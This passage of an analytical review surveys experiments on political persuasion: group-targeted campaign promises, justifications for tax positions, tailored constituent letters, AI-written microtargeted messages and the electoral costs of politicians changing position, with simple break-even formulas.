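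One possible reason was that city residents did not see an office clerk who coaches at a sports club as one of their own. For a follow-up in summer 2022, Haffert and colleagues recruited 2,850 residents of Germany's 150 largest cities and replaced Williams with Carolin Reuss, a graphic designer and single mother who volunteers at a climbing hall. The residents still disliked the promise to invest in cities, and they disliked a promise to invest in rural areas about as much, so generosity towards the countryside alone could not explain their reaction.

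Reuss also spoke about innovation and rents, with an antagonistic and a common-benefit version for each. The antagonistic version on rents blamed people moving in from the countryside and promised affordable housing for people in the cities. The common-benefit version described rising rents as a nationwide problem and promised to stop them everywhere. City residents rated the antagonistic versions below the control. They rated the common-benefit versions above it, most clearly on rents, and also found Reuss more credible in them. Since the control was a promise to be a voice for everyone, a concrete plan that helps everyone seems to work better than a general promise.

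Haffert and colleagues conclude that city voters accept the same policies once a candidate presents them as good for everyone. This somewhat overstates the result, because the policies also changed. The antagonistic candidate wanted the government to stop people moving to the cities, while the other wanted it to stop rent increases. One version put new innovation centres "in our cities" and the other put them "in the whole country". A Berliner might prefer a rent freeze to a curb on migration from Brandenburg, however either was presented. The original promise of investment in cities did not include the odd migration policy and also did badly, which supports their conclusion, but they did not test a version of that promise presented as good for everyone.

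City residents disliked the antagonistic versions about as much whether or not they thought rural people deserved better. People who wanted politicians to serve the public good reacted much like people who wanted them to serve their own constituents. City residents with a strong urban identity who also resented the countryside viewed the antagonistic versions considerably more favourably, but even they did not prefer them to the control.

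### Control condition, group or country

The American and European results could differ because the researchers compared promises with different things, because they named different groups, or because Americans react differently. The experiments test some of these explanations better than others.

The control condition is the easiest to check, because the second British study included a promise to everyone, from a candidate who said it was time to "stop differentiating between different groups in society". This promise raised ratings by more than a group promise did among outsiders (0.6 points) and by somewhat less than one did among members (1.2 points). If the control had been this promise instead of silence, a group promise would have lowered outsiders' ratings. However, respondents saw the promise to everyone alongside six candidates who each favoured a particular group, which may have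 made it sound better than it would have alone.

The two English results on rural areas also suggest that a promise to be a voice for everyone is popular. In January 2021, people in rural areas and small towns rated Smith 1.4 points higher for promising to prioritise them than for promising nothing. In September, an almost identical promise gained David Williams nothing detectable among rural residents in England, compared with a promise to be a voice for everyone. The studies differed in other respects, including who counted as rural, but a popular baseline would produce this gap. It would also cast some doubt on how strongly city residents dislike being courted. Candidates who courted them lost 0.7 to 1.1 points, about what they would lose by dropping a popular promise to everyone, so city residents might not have minded much compared with hearing no promise. The lower ratings that upper-middle-class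 Americans gave for a promise to their own class are better evidence of real dislike, because the comparison was with a candidate who promised nothing.

The baseline could explain somewhere between a third and nearly all of Hersh and Schaffner's penalty for naming Latinos or unions, but at most little more than half of the penalty for naming religious conservatives. This assumes that Williams's promise to the middle class in their American study had as large an effect as the British promise to everyone. Ratings in the first British study had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the promise to everyone raised them by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 of a standard deviation. On the American scale that is about 8 to 17 points, against penalties of 18 to 22 points for naming Latinos or unions and 30 to 36 for naming religious conservatives. The lower estimates of the baseline's share are more likely,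 since Hersh and Schaffner asked about voting, and in Britain promises affected votes less than ratings.

A very sparse control can also mislead in the other direction. Dassonneville and colleagues acknowledge that people who read a promise had more information than people who read only a party name, and that this alone might have changed their ratings. If voters prefer a candidate who says something to one who says nothing, part of the outsiders' goodwill has little to do with the group the promise addressed. That preference can't explain all the ratings, because older people rated Smith lower for a statement of the same length about the young.

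The choice of group has a large effect even when the country and the control stay the same. Among British outsiders, the promise to workers did 1.7 points better than the promise to the young. Working-class Americans penalised a candidate by 2 or 3 points for promising to prioritise the upper middle class, but upper-middle-class Americans did not penalise one for promising to prioritise the working class. Dassonneville and colleagues think they found so little backlash because they had mostly chosen groups that the public considers deserving. That explanation is plausible for religious conservatives, whom many Democrats would not consider deserving, but Hersh and Schaffner did not ask respondents what they thought each group deserved, so it can't be checked against their data.

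Antagonistic wording cannot explain the American penalties, because the American Williams criticised nobody. The candidates who courted workers at the expense of the upper middle class or business were not penalised.

For appeals based on class and place, country seems to matter least. Robison and colleagues used nearly the same text in Denmark and the United States and found similar reactions to the promise to workers. The British study's results were close to both. City residents in Germany and England reacted almost identically. The American sample was not representative, with 55% Democrats and 30% Republicans, but it should still have shown a strong American aversion to promises aimed at other people if one existed.

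The results for ethnic appeals are harder to explain. White British respondents on average rewarded a promise to ethnic minorities, while Ostfeld's white Democrats became less supportive of candidates who courted Latinos. The choice of baseline does little to explain this difference, because Ostfeld's comparison headline contained no promise to everyone. Americans may react differently to ethnic appeals specifically, "ethnic minorities" may sound more deserving than one named minority, or Ostfeld's respondents may have worried that their own party's character would change. No experiment has tested the same ethnic appeal against the same control in both countries.

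## One tax position defended with different reasons

Carolin Reuss's messages to city residents differed in both their policies and who would benefit, so they can't show the effect of changing only the reasons. The two survey experiments in *Costly Values* come closer to showing this, because they concern the reason a politician gives for a position on tax. They also better match the situation of an advocacy group that wants one law and has several arguments for it.

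Peterson and Simonovits wanted to know whether a well-chosen reason can win back people who dislike a politician's position. A voter who opposes his tax policy might forgive him if he cites evidence that it works or appeals to a value she holds. If so, politicians could take unpopular positions and limit the damage by giving each group of voters the reason it likes best.

The reasons changed support only slightly among the people each message was meant for. Peterson and Simonovits's margin of error was narrow enough to rule out large benefits. This is a stronger result than failing to find any, because an experiment with few respondents often has a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and a big gain.

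Messages that reached the wrong people could also reduce the politician's support. Druckman describes a justification based on fairness that did little for the politician among people who shared his position on tax and lowered his support among people who did not. Opponents apparently preferred a politician who just took the position to one who also called it fair. A popular baseline is therefore a less plausible explanation for this penalty than for Williams's losses.

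### Why a value can repel people

Suppose a politician wants to raise taxes on high incomes, and a shop owner opposes this because she thinks employers will hire fewer people. If he says the tax would pay for 5,000 nurses, she can doubt the figure without taking offence, but if he says the tax is only fair, he implies that she is defending something unfair. Peterson and Simonovits cite a 2012 paper by Minson and Monin on "do-gooder derogation", the tendency to disparage people with moral motives because we expect them to reproach us.

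His appeal to fairness may also make her worry about his other policies, since a politician who raises a tax for that reason could go on to propose rent controls. A simple rating of him can't show whether she resents the reproach or fears what he will do next.

Perhaps fairness was the wrong value for that audience. Druckman cites a 2008 study in which Doherty found that candidates can gain support by appealing to values their own side doesn't usually invoke, as when Democrats appeal to traditional morality. In a 2013 study by Feinberg and Willer, conservatives became more supportive of environmental laws after reading about them in terms of purity and sanctity. But Severson and Coleman found in 2015 that neither a religious argument nor one about economic efficiency made conservatives more supportive of climate policy. Also, Feinberg and Willer measured support for a policy, whereas Peterson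 and Simonovits measured support for a politician. A conservative could come to support clean air laws and still dislike the Democrat who proposed them.

### Senators who wrote two different letters

Real politicians vary what they tell people about a single vote. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, studied this during the 2007–08 Congress, when a bill for comprehensive immigration reform died because the Senate voted against ending debate on it. They arranged for each of the 100 senators to receive the same two letters from constituents, one supporting reform and one opposing it.

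The senators answered constituents who disagreed with them as often as those who agreed, and were equally willing to tell both groups how they had voted. But most changed the rest of the letter to suit the constituent's view, which Grose and colleagues call compensating. A senator who supported reform would admit it when writing to an opponent, then mention amendments to spend more on border security. A senator who had voted the other way would tell a supporter of reform about his efforts to reunite families and admit more skilled workers.

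They then showed members of the public examples of the letters. People were more likely to support a senator who compensated than one who only set out his or her position on the vote, but they were less likely to know what that position was. Chipman (2015), in *Neil Malhotra*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports that nearly everyone who read an untailored letter could say how the senator had voted. Tailored letters also stated the vote, but accuracy among their readers was almost half as high, about what they would have achieved by guessing between the two possible answers.

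Tailoring helped these senators a good deal and Peterson and Simonovits's politician very little, probably because the senators added other positions that the reader would like instead of giving a new reason for the same vote. Many readers then concluded that the senator agreed with them about the bill, so much of the gain may have come from a mistaken belief that the senator's position was close to their own. The licensing group could do the same by telling conservatives that it wants licences and also opposes any new tax on AI companies. This might win more support than an argument about national sovereignty, but some of the new supporters might not realise that they were supporting licences.

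The experiment measured how people react to one letter, not how they would react to seeing the other as well. Every sentence in the two letters could be true, and one senator could consistently hold all the positions in them. A constituent who compared the letters might still feel, with some justification, that the senator had tried to mislead her.

Broockman and Butler, in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, tested the effect of giving reasons more directly, by having state legislators write to their own constituents. In one study, some constituents received a letter in which their legislator disagreed with them, and others received no letter. In a second, some letters stated the legislator's opinion very briefly and others explained it in detail. The letters moved constituents towards the legislator's view, and constituents did not think worse of a legislator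 for disagreeing with them. Both results held whether or not the legislator gave reasons. This fits the finding that giving reasons gains little, but the studies found no sign of the penalty.

### When listeners suspect another motive

In most of these experiments, only the politician explains what he is doing, but real politicians have rivals who will offer a less flattering explanation. Poliscidata's *Elites' Self-Explanations Fail When Others Hint at Hidden Motives* summarises three preregistered survey experiments published in the *British Journal of Political Science*. Officials' explanations became ineffective once someone else suggested an ulterior motive, and even partisan critics with little credibility weakened them. An AI company could therefore weaken the licensing group's appeal somewhat by telling union members that the group cares about their votes and not their jobs, even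 if they don't much trust the company.

Just learning that a message is tailored seems to matter less. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of political advertisements matched to the viewer's personality. Some viewers saw a pop-up warning that the advertisement might be targeted at them, but the matched advertisements were still more persuasive than unmatched ones. An advertisement written for extroverts doesn't hide what its sponsor wants, so the warning gave viewers little reason to distrust it. People might react more strongly to a warning that the sponsor was telling their opponents something different.

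### How much tailoring gains

A competent campaign that sends everyone the same message will send its best one, so a tailored message has to beat that. Tappin and colleagues made this comparison in the 2023 study that found the 70% advantage for matched messages. MIT News' *Study* describes their method. In 2022, more than 23,000 people took part in a first round, and most of them watched one of many video advertisements for either an immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers used a computer model to identify which advertisement worked best on which kind of person. In a second round with more than 5,000 other people, some saw the advertisement matched to them, some saw the best advertisement overall and some saw one picked at random.

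The model did as well with one fact about a person, such as party, as with up to four. Its advantage differed greatly between the two policies. The 70% advantage is relative, so the gain in points depends on how persuasive the best general advertisement is. If that advertisement raises support by 3 points, a matched one raises it by about 5. Few advocacy groups could afford to test their advertisements on 23,000 people first.

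AI language models can now write a separate message for each reader, which removes most of the work of writing them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether such messages work better, using 200-word messages on four issues written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Some readers got a message tailored to their own age, party and other traits, some got one tailored to traits they did not have, and some got the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

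| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Not tailored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The untailored message clearly beat the tailored one on China and NATO, though the difference between their averages could be due to chance. Telling GPT-4 more about the reader did not help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on crude stereotypes of what, say, a Democrat believes, and so written off-putting messages.

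In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4, in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration in one experiment and on teachers' political views in the classroom in the other. The persuasive messages and conversations typically moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and a message written for the individual did about as well as a generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point advantage from tailoring, so any undetected advantage was probably smaller.

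*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of the effect of personalization. In three experiments, 19 AI models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults in conversations about 707 political issues. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and never more than 1 point with any method. In one method, the model read each person's explanation of why they held their view, which is more than a campaign usually knows about a voter. Telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6. The focus on facts therefore added 2.3 points, about five times as much as personalization, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

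Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to reframe their arguments around the listener's moral values, much as Feinberg and Willer had done for conservatives. These models were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. A carefully written appeal to purity may still increase support for environmental laws, but moral reframing seems to be a poor general method across hundreds of issues.

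### Climate messages and charity appeals

Climate campaigners, like AI safety groups, want a policy they can defend on many grounds. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of British adults to choose between pairs of messages with randomly varied policies and arguments. They then combined the most popular elements into one message about tax incentives, investment and energy security. In a second sample, 52% of people who saw this message supported net zero policies, compared with 42% of those who saw no message.

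Sorace and colleagues compared it with messages that a model assembled for each person. These did better only among people who already favoured climate action. Messages that people were predicted to dislike also reduced support more than messages they were predicted to like increased it. They conclude that this kind of targeting is more useful to a policy's opponents than to its supporters. But their messages varied the policies as well as the arguments, so some readers were probably rejecting a ban or a tax rather than the reason given for it.

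A single message can also work on both sides of a political divide. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested ten well-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, several of them shifted the attitudes of both Democrats and Republicans, but even the strongest message changed beliefs by only a few percentage points.

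*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested a climate appeal tailored to parents in an experiment with 1,654 people. Parents read an AI-written letter from their own child in the future, a letter from an unspecified future person, or a factual climate report. The letter from the child was no better than the other letter at raising support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity, and neither letter was clearly better than the report.

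Some recent results are more favourable. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, each with about 650 Americans who could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among six cancer charities. Each person read six short posts. Some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, and others to somebody as different as possible, so a religious, conservative older man might read a post written for young, liberal women with no religion. Tailoring produced a gain only in the second experiment, and tailoring to the wrong person produced a penalty only in the first, so both effects are uncertain.

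*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* covers four studies of political advertisements matched to personality. It estimates that a perfectly matched advertisement would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000 than a typical mismatched one, which could decide a close election. But a mismatched advertisement is easier to outperform than the best general one, and the estimate is based on how persuasive people found the advertisements, which may differ from how far they changed their minds.

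AI models have improved a lot since most of these experiments, and newer ones may be better at judging what will convince a particular person. But they also write better general messages, so the advantage of tailoring won't necessarily grow.

### The penalty that would cancel the gain

A gain of half a point is worth having if nobody reads the wrong version. Suppose a group sends every audience its own version, and a share p of people see one meant for somebody else instead. (The earlier break-even leakage rate assumed that only one audience got a special message.) Compared with sending everyone the best general message, average support changes by

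(1 − p) × gain − p × loss

so the loss that exactly cancels the gain is

loss* = gain × (1 − p) / p

The table gives this loss in percentage points for three possible gains: the average gain Hackenburg and colleagues found from personalization, the largest gain from any of their methods, and one large enough that Argyle and colleagues would probably have detected it.

| Gain from tailoring | 5% see the wrong version | 10% | 25% |
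| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.43 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 38 | 18 | 6 |

Hackenburg and Margetts's wrongly tailored messages moved opinion by 3.1 points less than their untailored ones, which gives a rough figure for the actual loss. With that loss, a gain of 0.43 points disappears once about 12% of people see the wrong version, and a gain of 2 points disappears at about 39%. If campaigns were wrong about every audience as often as Hersh thinks they are about Latinos, around 25% of people would see the wrong version, and only the larger gain would remain.

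This loss is fairly mild, because readers of the wrong version still became more favourable than people who read nothing. The fairness argument in *Costly Values* did worse than no argument among opponents of the tax. A group whose reasons offend people could therefore lose much more than 3 points, and the losses would be heaviest among the people it most needed to persuade.

Candidates can lose far more. Williams lost about 20 points among outsiders for naming Latinos, and a penalty that large would cancel a gain of 0.43 points if only 2% of people saw the wrong version. But Williams lost support for himself, while tailoring mostly increases support for policies, and losing a parent's goodwill hurts an advocacy group less than losing her vote hurts a candidate.

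## Politicians who change their position on an issue

A politician who can't win people over with a better reason for a position can change the position instead. In the late 1970s, after critics accused Jimmy Carter of "waffling", psychologists began testing how people react to this, usually on fewer than 100 students at a time. *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism* (Gooch, 2022) reviews these early experiments, in which students thought people who changed their minds were less decisive, less reliable and worse leaders than people who did not. But the students generally did not penalise a politician who had moved towards their own view. Political scientists have since run larger experiments, but they still disagree about how much inconsistency hurts a politician among people who like the new position.

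### Mark Jones switches sides

In both experiments in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller asked people to judge Mark Jones, an invented state representative who hoped to enter the US House of Representatives. In the first, they randomly assigned Jones positions on abortion, nuclear power and raising the retirement age for Social Security, the public pension. Some respondents read only his current positions, while others also read that he had switched sides on abortion, either the previous year or 20 years earlier. The second experiment added a fourth issue, sending American ground troops to fight Islamic State, and Jones either had not switched or had switched on one of the four issues the previous year. Every version, including those in which he had not switched, mentioned that an opponent was attacking his policies and leadership.

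Respondents rated on seven-point scales how likely they would be to vote for Jones, how well he was doing his job and how they felt about him as a person. They also said whether he was honest and trustworthy enough for the House, and whether he would make tough decisions well. Doherty and colleagues combined the five answers into one scale. Switching affected all five similarly, so people who thought less of Jones's character after a switch took this into account when saying how likely they were to vote for him.

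Switching hurt Jones more on some issues than on others, and a switch from 20 years ago did less damage than a recent one. By contrast, Doherty and colleagues note that people are no more forgiving of a financial scandal when it happened long ago. Respondents did not seem to care whether the switch made Jones's platform more consistently liberal or conservative. Jones never explained why he had switched, and a good reason might have reduced the damage.

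Doherty and colleagues found that people preferred a politician who had moved to their side of an issue to one who had stayed on the other side. The difference was clear for abortion and ground troops, borderline for nuclear power, and could easily have been due to chance for the retirement age. But they concluded that switching may lose a politician support overall unless a supermajority of the public favours the new position.

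### Why a simple majority is not enough

Both findings can be true because the character penalty applies to all voters, while switching gains the agreement of some voters and loses that of others. The ratings below are invented, and assume that agreeing with a voter adds 25 points out of 100 and that switching subtracts 10.

| Jones's record | Voters who favour the new position | Voters who favour the old position |
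| --- | --- | --- |
| Always held the old position | 40 | 65 |
| Always held the new position | 65 | 40 |
| Switched from old to new | 55 | 30 |

When Jones switches, his rating rises by 15 points among voters who favour the new position and falls by 35 among those who favour the old one. If the public is evenly divided, his average rating falls by 10 points.

More generally, let D be the value of agreement, p the character penalty and s the share of people who favour the new position. Switching changes the average rating by

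s × (D − p) − (1 − s) × (D + p) = (2s − 1) × D − p

which is positive only when

s > 1/2 + p / (2D)

With D = 25 and p = 10, the threshold is 70%. If 60% of people favour the new position, switching to it puts Jones in the majority, but his average rating still falls by 5 points. If the penalty is larger than the value of agreement, the threshold is above 100%, so he would lose support by switching even if everyone favoured the new position.

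The formula assumes everybody has an opinion. People who don't care about the issue gain nothing from the switch but may still think less of Jones for it. Doherty and colleagues point out that a switch therefore does more damage when more people are indifferent. When some people are indifferent, supporters of the new position have to outnumber opponents by more than p/D, which is 40 percentage points in the example. If a fifth of the public has no view, Jones needs at least 60% in favour and no more than 20% against.

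Doherty and colleagues give two estimates for abortion, based on real data, that we can use to work out a rough threshold. When the public is evenly divided, they expect a switch to lower Jones's rating by 0.229 units on their combined scale. This is an estimate of p, because the gains and losses from agreement cancel out. They expect essentially no penalty when 40% of the public strongly support the new position, 40% oppose it only somewhat and 20% are indifferent.

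When scoring agreement, they counted a moderate opinion as a third of a strong one. If that ratio is about right, the second estimate implies that agreement is worth about 0.86 units to someone with a strong opinion. The threshold is then around 63% if both sides feel strongly and 90% if both feel only moderately. Changing position may therefore be safer for a politician on an issue people care about, provided most of them are on the new side, than on one they care little about.

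The threshold also falls as people forgive the switch. In the invented example, if 65% of people favour the new position, Jones's average rating falls by 2.5 points at first. If the penalty later halves to 5 points while opinion stays the same, his rating ends up 2.5 points above where it started. He benefits sooner if opinion is moving towards his new position, and Doherty and colleagues suggest that Barack Obama may have had this in mind when he came out in favour of same-sex marriage.

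But an election depends on how voters rate Jones against his rival, rather than on his average rating. If people voted on this issue alone and the rival had always held the old position, switching would win Jones the vote of everyone who favoured the new one, since they would rate him at 55 and the rival at 40. He would therefore need only a simple majority to favour the new position. If the rival had always held the new position, switching would lose Jones every vote, because the two would agree but only Jones would have changed his position. Real voters have other reasons to choose between candidates, so the effect would be less extreme, but the supermajority rule best describes someone who needs general goodwill rather than more votes than a particular rival.

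### Do people forgive a switch they like?

Sarah Croco, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the penalty disappears when people like the new position. In her experiments on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some of them with Scott Gartner, people judged fictional senators whose press releases showed a change of position. According to Gooch's review, respondents did not penalise senators who ended up on their side. Croco described similar results from surveys in 2016 and 2019 in MPR News' *The political ‘flip-flop’ attack doesn't always pack a punch for voters* (2024). People assume that a politician who moves towards them has "seen the light", and call one who moves away unprincipled or stupid.

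Doherty and colleagues looked for this pattern but found no detectable link between how harshly respondents judged a switch and whether they agreed with Jones's current position. They caution that two opposite reactions could be cancelling each other out. Some people may forgive a switch because they like the result, while others may doubt that Jones means it and so give him less credit for agreeing with them.

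The disagreement affects the threshold less than one might expect. If only the people who dislike the new position impose the penalty, switching raises the average rating when

s > (D + p) / (2D + p)

which gives about 58% in the invented example instead of 70%. Jones would still need more than a bare majority, because the people he abandoned would mark him down both for his new position and for having changed it.

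Croco's results may also reflect something particular to wars. Gooch points out that when some of these experiments took place, the public was turning against the Iraq war and many politicians were changing position on it. Respondents may have seen such a change as normal. No obvious event explained Jones's switch on abortion.

Tomz and Van Houweling also found that changing position can hurt a politician. But their results suggest that constituents would hardly punish a politician for changing position on an important issue if they overwhelmingly favoured the new position. This is close to what the formula predicts, since such a politician gains D − p from nearly all his constituents.

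Meijers isolated the character penalty by not telling people which way a politician had moved, in an experiment covered in PsyPost's *No gender bias in voter reactions to political flip-flopping, study finds*. In December 2022, 6,957 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, read a newspaper-style report card on a candidate called Koen or Eva. Half read that the candidate had changed position more often than other politicians, particularly on childcare, climate and immigration. The others read that the candidate had changed position less often and had been steadfast on those issues. No version gave the candidate's party or actual positions.

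The candidate who often changed position scored about 10% lower overall and 11% lower on trustworthiness. Respondents also thought this candidate less honest, less competent and, above all, less decisive. They reacted about equally whether the candidate was called Koen or Eva. But the share willing to vote for the candidate fell by only about 2%. Meijers's respondents were disproportionately male and well educated, though the results hardly changed when he weighted the sample to better match the population.

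This is good evidence that people dislike inconsistency for its own sake. It is weaker evidence of how much a single switch hurts a politician, because the report card described a habit. The study also compared an unusually changeable politician with an unusually steadfast one, so part of the gap may be a reward for steadfastness. Participants never learned what the candidate stood for, so they couldn't decide that the new position made up for the change. Meijers's results are therefore consistent with Croco's claim that people overlook a switch in their favour.

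Party loyalty may explain why the candidate's reputation suffered much more than people's willingness to vote for the candidate, although Meijers did not mention parties. Croco told MPR News that most American voters are so committed to their party's candidate that accusations of flip-flopping have little effect. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Kamala Harris dropped her earlier support for a ban on fracking and for Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan. Donald Trump no longer wanted to ban TikTok and gave varying answers on abortion. Croco thought only a change on abortion could do serious damage, because the issue has two clear sides and Trump could lose evangelical voters by moving towards the more popular one. A Democrat annoyed by Harris's change on fracking would probably have found Trump's position on it worse.

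### Whether people believe the new position

The arithmetic so far applies to people who take the new position at face value. But someone who wants legal abortion might reasonably suspect that a politician who became pro-choice last year will change back. Suppose people think there is an 80% chance he will act on his new position and a 20% chance he will act on his old one. The switch then changes the value of agreement by 20 points instead of 25, and the threshold rises from 70% to 75%.

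People update their view of a politician's policies after a switch. Gooch told respondents about a congressional candidate who promised to let more asylum seekers into the United States and dropped the idea once in office. They placed him near the middle of a scale from very conservative to very liberal, while a candidate who kept the promise was placed well on the liberal side. The share who couldn't place the candidate at all was about 7 percentage points higher for the one who broke the promise.

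How readily people believe a politician's new position may depend on who they are. Fernandez-Vazquez and Theodoridis found in 2020 that partisans decide which promises to believe. If a politician's old supporters believe he has changed but his new allies doubt it, he loses more support than he gains, and the threshold rises further.

Voters may also be less likely to believe a politician who moves to a popular position. *When Can Political Parties Credibly Change Their Policies?*, which reports two preregistered survey experiments, argues that voters use the direction of a change to guess at a party's motives. Moving to an unpopular position looks principled because the party has something to lose, while moving to a popular one looks opportunistic. If so, p varies with the popularity of the new position. A politician needs a large majority on his new side to make up for the penalty, but the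 larger the majority, the more he seems to be following the polls. When a party moves to an unpopular position, voters believe it is sincere, but most of them dislike the position.

How the politician defended the old position also matters. Adams, writing for the University of Utah, describes research by Tamar Kreps and co-authors which found that audiences think people should not break moral commitments, and see leaders who abandon a moral stand as hypocritical. A politician who opposed a tax because it would reduce employment can point to new job figures when he changes his mind, but one who called the tax theft is more likely to look hypocritical. Moral reasons can also offend people when he first gives them.

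### When critics accuse a politician of flip-flopping

Gooch mainly wanted to test whether critics make things worse for a politician who changes position. The 2,694 people in his experiment first read that the country accepted at most 15,000 asylum seekers a year and that a candidate wanted to raise this limit to 50,000. Some read nothing more. Others learned that the candidate had won and either still wanted 50,000 or now supported the existing limit. Some of those who read about the change also read that voters, the media or political activists were criticising the candidate for flip-flopping. Everyone then rated the candidate from 0 to 100.

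| What respondents read | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Campaign position only | 49.0 |
| Kept the position in office | 53.3 |
| Switched | 42.8 |
| Switched, and voters criticised it | 46.4 |
| Switched, and the media criticised it | 46.6 |
| Switched, and activists criticised it | 44.9 |

Criticism from voters or the media raised the ratings by nearly 4 points compared with switching alone, although Gooch had predicted that criticism would lower them further. The rise after criticism from activists was smaller and could be due to chance. Ratings of competence followed the same pattern. Gooch suggests that people thought the critics were piling on and felt some sympathy for the candidate.

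The evidence for this is fairly weak. The two gains in favourability are statistically significant by the usual standard, since luck alone would produce gains this large only 3.2% and 2.3% of the time. But Gooch tested three kinds of critic, and neither gain would meet the stricter standard that researchers often apply to three comparisons. He also expected the opposite result, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

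Even if the effect is real, a politician may not benefit when critics expose a switch. Respondents who read about the criticism already knew that the candidate had switched, but in a real campaign, many people learn of a switch from the accusation. For them, the relevant comparison is between the candidate they thought had kept his word, at 53.3, and the candidate who switched and faced criticism from voters, at 46.4. He would lose about 7 points because of the accusation.

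Accusing a politician of changing position can also help people remember the new position. The Psychonomic Society's *All previous statements are inoperative* describes a study in which Putnam and colleagues showed people two debates and asked some of them to watch the second for changes of position. When these people later recalled that a candidate had changed position, they remembered the new position better than positions that had stayed the same. A rival who publicises a switch may therefore help the politician among people who like the new position, though the study did not measure votes.

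The fall of 10.5 points between the candidate who kept his promise and the one who switched also combines the character penalty, p, with a change in agreement. Respondents who wanted to admit more asylum seekers would have disliked the new position whoever held it. Gooch can't separate the two effects because the study had no candidate who supported the limit of 15,000 from the start. The switch also broke a campaign promise almost immediately, which people may resent more than a change made between elections.

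### Evidence from real elections

In 2004, George W. Bush attacked John Kerry for changing his position on the Iraq war, and according to MPR News the attack stuck. Kerry lost, but the election can't show how he would have done if he had been consistent. Comparing many politicians doesn't solve this problem, because they tend to switch when they expect it to do them little harm, just as they choose when to be vague. A 2017 LSE article describes this in the US Congress. Members usually stick to their recorded positions, but on final votes they will contradict them when economic conditions in their district change. They are less likely to do so on procedural votes, which are harder for the public to follow.

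Margit Tavits studied elections in 23 democracies over 40 years. According to *Hobgoblins of Voter Minds*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, she found that parties gained votes after changing their economic positions and lost votes after changing their social ones. They lost votes on social issues even when they moved in the same direction as public opinion. This fits Kreps's finding about moral commitments, since Tavits counted traditional morality and national identity as social issues, though she also counted the welfare state and environmental protection.

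Tavits's results on social issues look worse for politicians than Croco's, even though a party that follows public opinion should end up on the more popular side. This may be because a party in a multiparty system depends on a minority who chose it partly for its old position. For example, 65% of the country might favour the new position, but only 30% of the party's own voters. Moving would then lose the party many of its supporters, and the people it hoped to attract could already vote for another party.

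Local politicians in Denmark also seem to lose votes when they switch parties. Thygesen and Jensen (2025), in *When politicians switch parties*, used results from municipal elections between 2009 and 2021. Councillors who changed party during their term received 0.33 percentage points fewer votes at the next election. In a municipality with 30,000 eligible voters, that is about 100 personal votes, which may be a substantial loss for a councillor. Those who seemed to switch for their own advantage lost more than those who seemed to switch out of conviction, as we would expect if voters care about motives.

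Councillors who switched early in the term also lost more than those who switched late, whereas Jones lost less for an old change than for a recent one. A few years may be too short for voters to forget, or an early switch may give more of them time to hear about it. A change of party also differs from a change of policy, because a councillor can switch parties without changing any opinions. Some of the lost votes were probably for the old party rather than for the councillor.

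In *Does Media Coverage of Flip-Flopping Reduce Party Support in Elections?*, Nasr examines how voters hear about policy reversals. He sorted British newspaper reports of parties changing their policies by whether they presented the change as pragmatic or responsive, or as opportunistic or unreliable. Most coverage was negative, especially during election campaigns, and parties that received more of this negative coverage tended to do worse at the polls.

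This seems to contradict Gooch, whose candidate did better when the media criticised his switch. But the newspapers probably told many readers about reversals they would otherwise have missed, while Gooch's respondents all knew about the switch. Nasr's result also doesn't prove that the coverage made the parties lose votes. A party that is already losing support has more reason to abandon its policies, and journalists may be more likely to describe its reversals as desperate.

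## Changes of position explained by new evidence or a crisis

Mark Jones never explained why he had switched sides, but real politicians usually do. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of Germany's nuclear power plants when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. She then turned against nuclear power, citing the accident as a reason. John Kerry did less well explaining his votes on Iraq war funding: "I actually did vote for the $87 billion before I voted against it."

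Experiments have had mixed results on whether voters forgive a politician for changing her mind when the facts change, though most people would probably agree that she should.

### Four reasons for a U-turn

In *The times they are a‐changin'*, Nasr and Hoes (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 3,127 Germans in October and November 2022. Respondents gave their own views on vaccinating children against Covid-19 and on Germany's plan to phase out nuclear power, then read about an invented party's position on each. A control group read a single statement, randomly chosen to be for or against. Four other groups read an old statement, a new one that contradicted it, and political experts' explanation of why the party had reversed its position.

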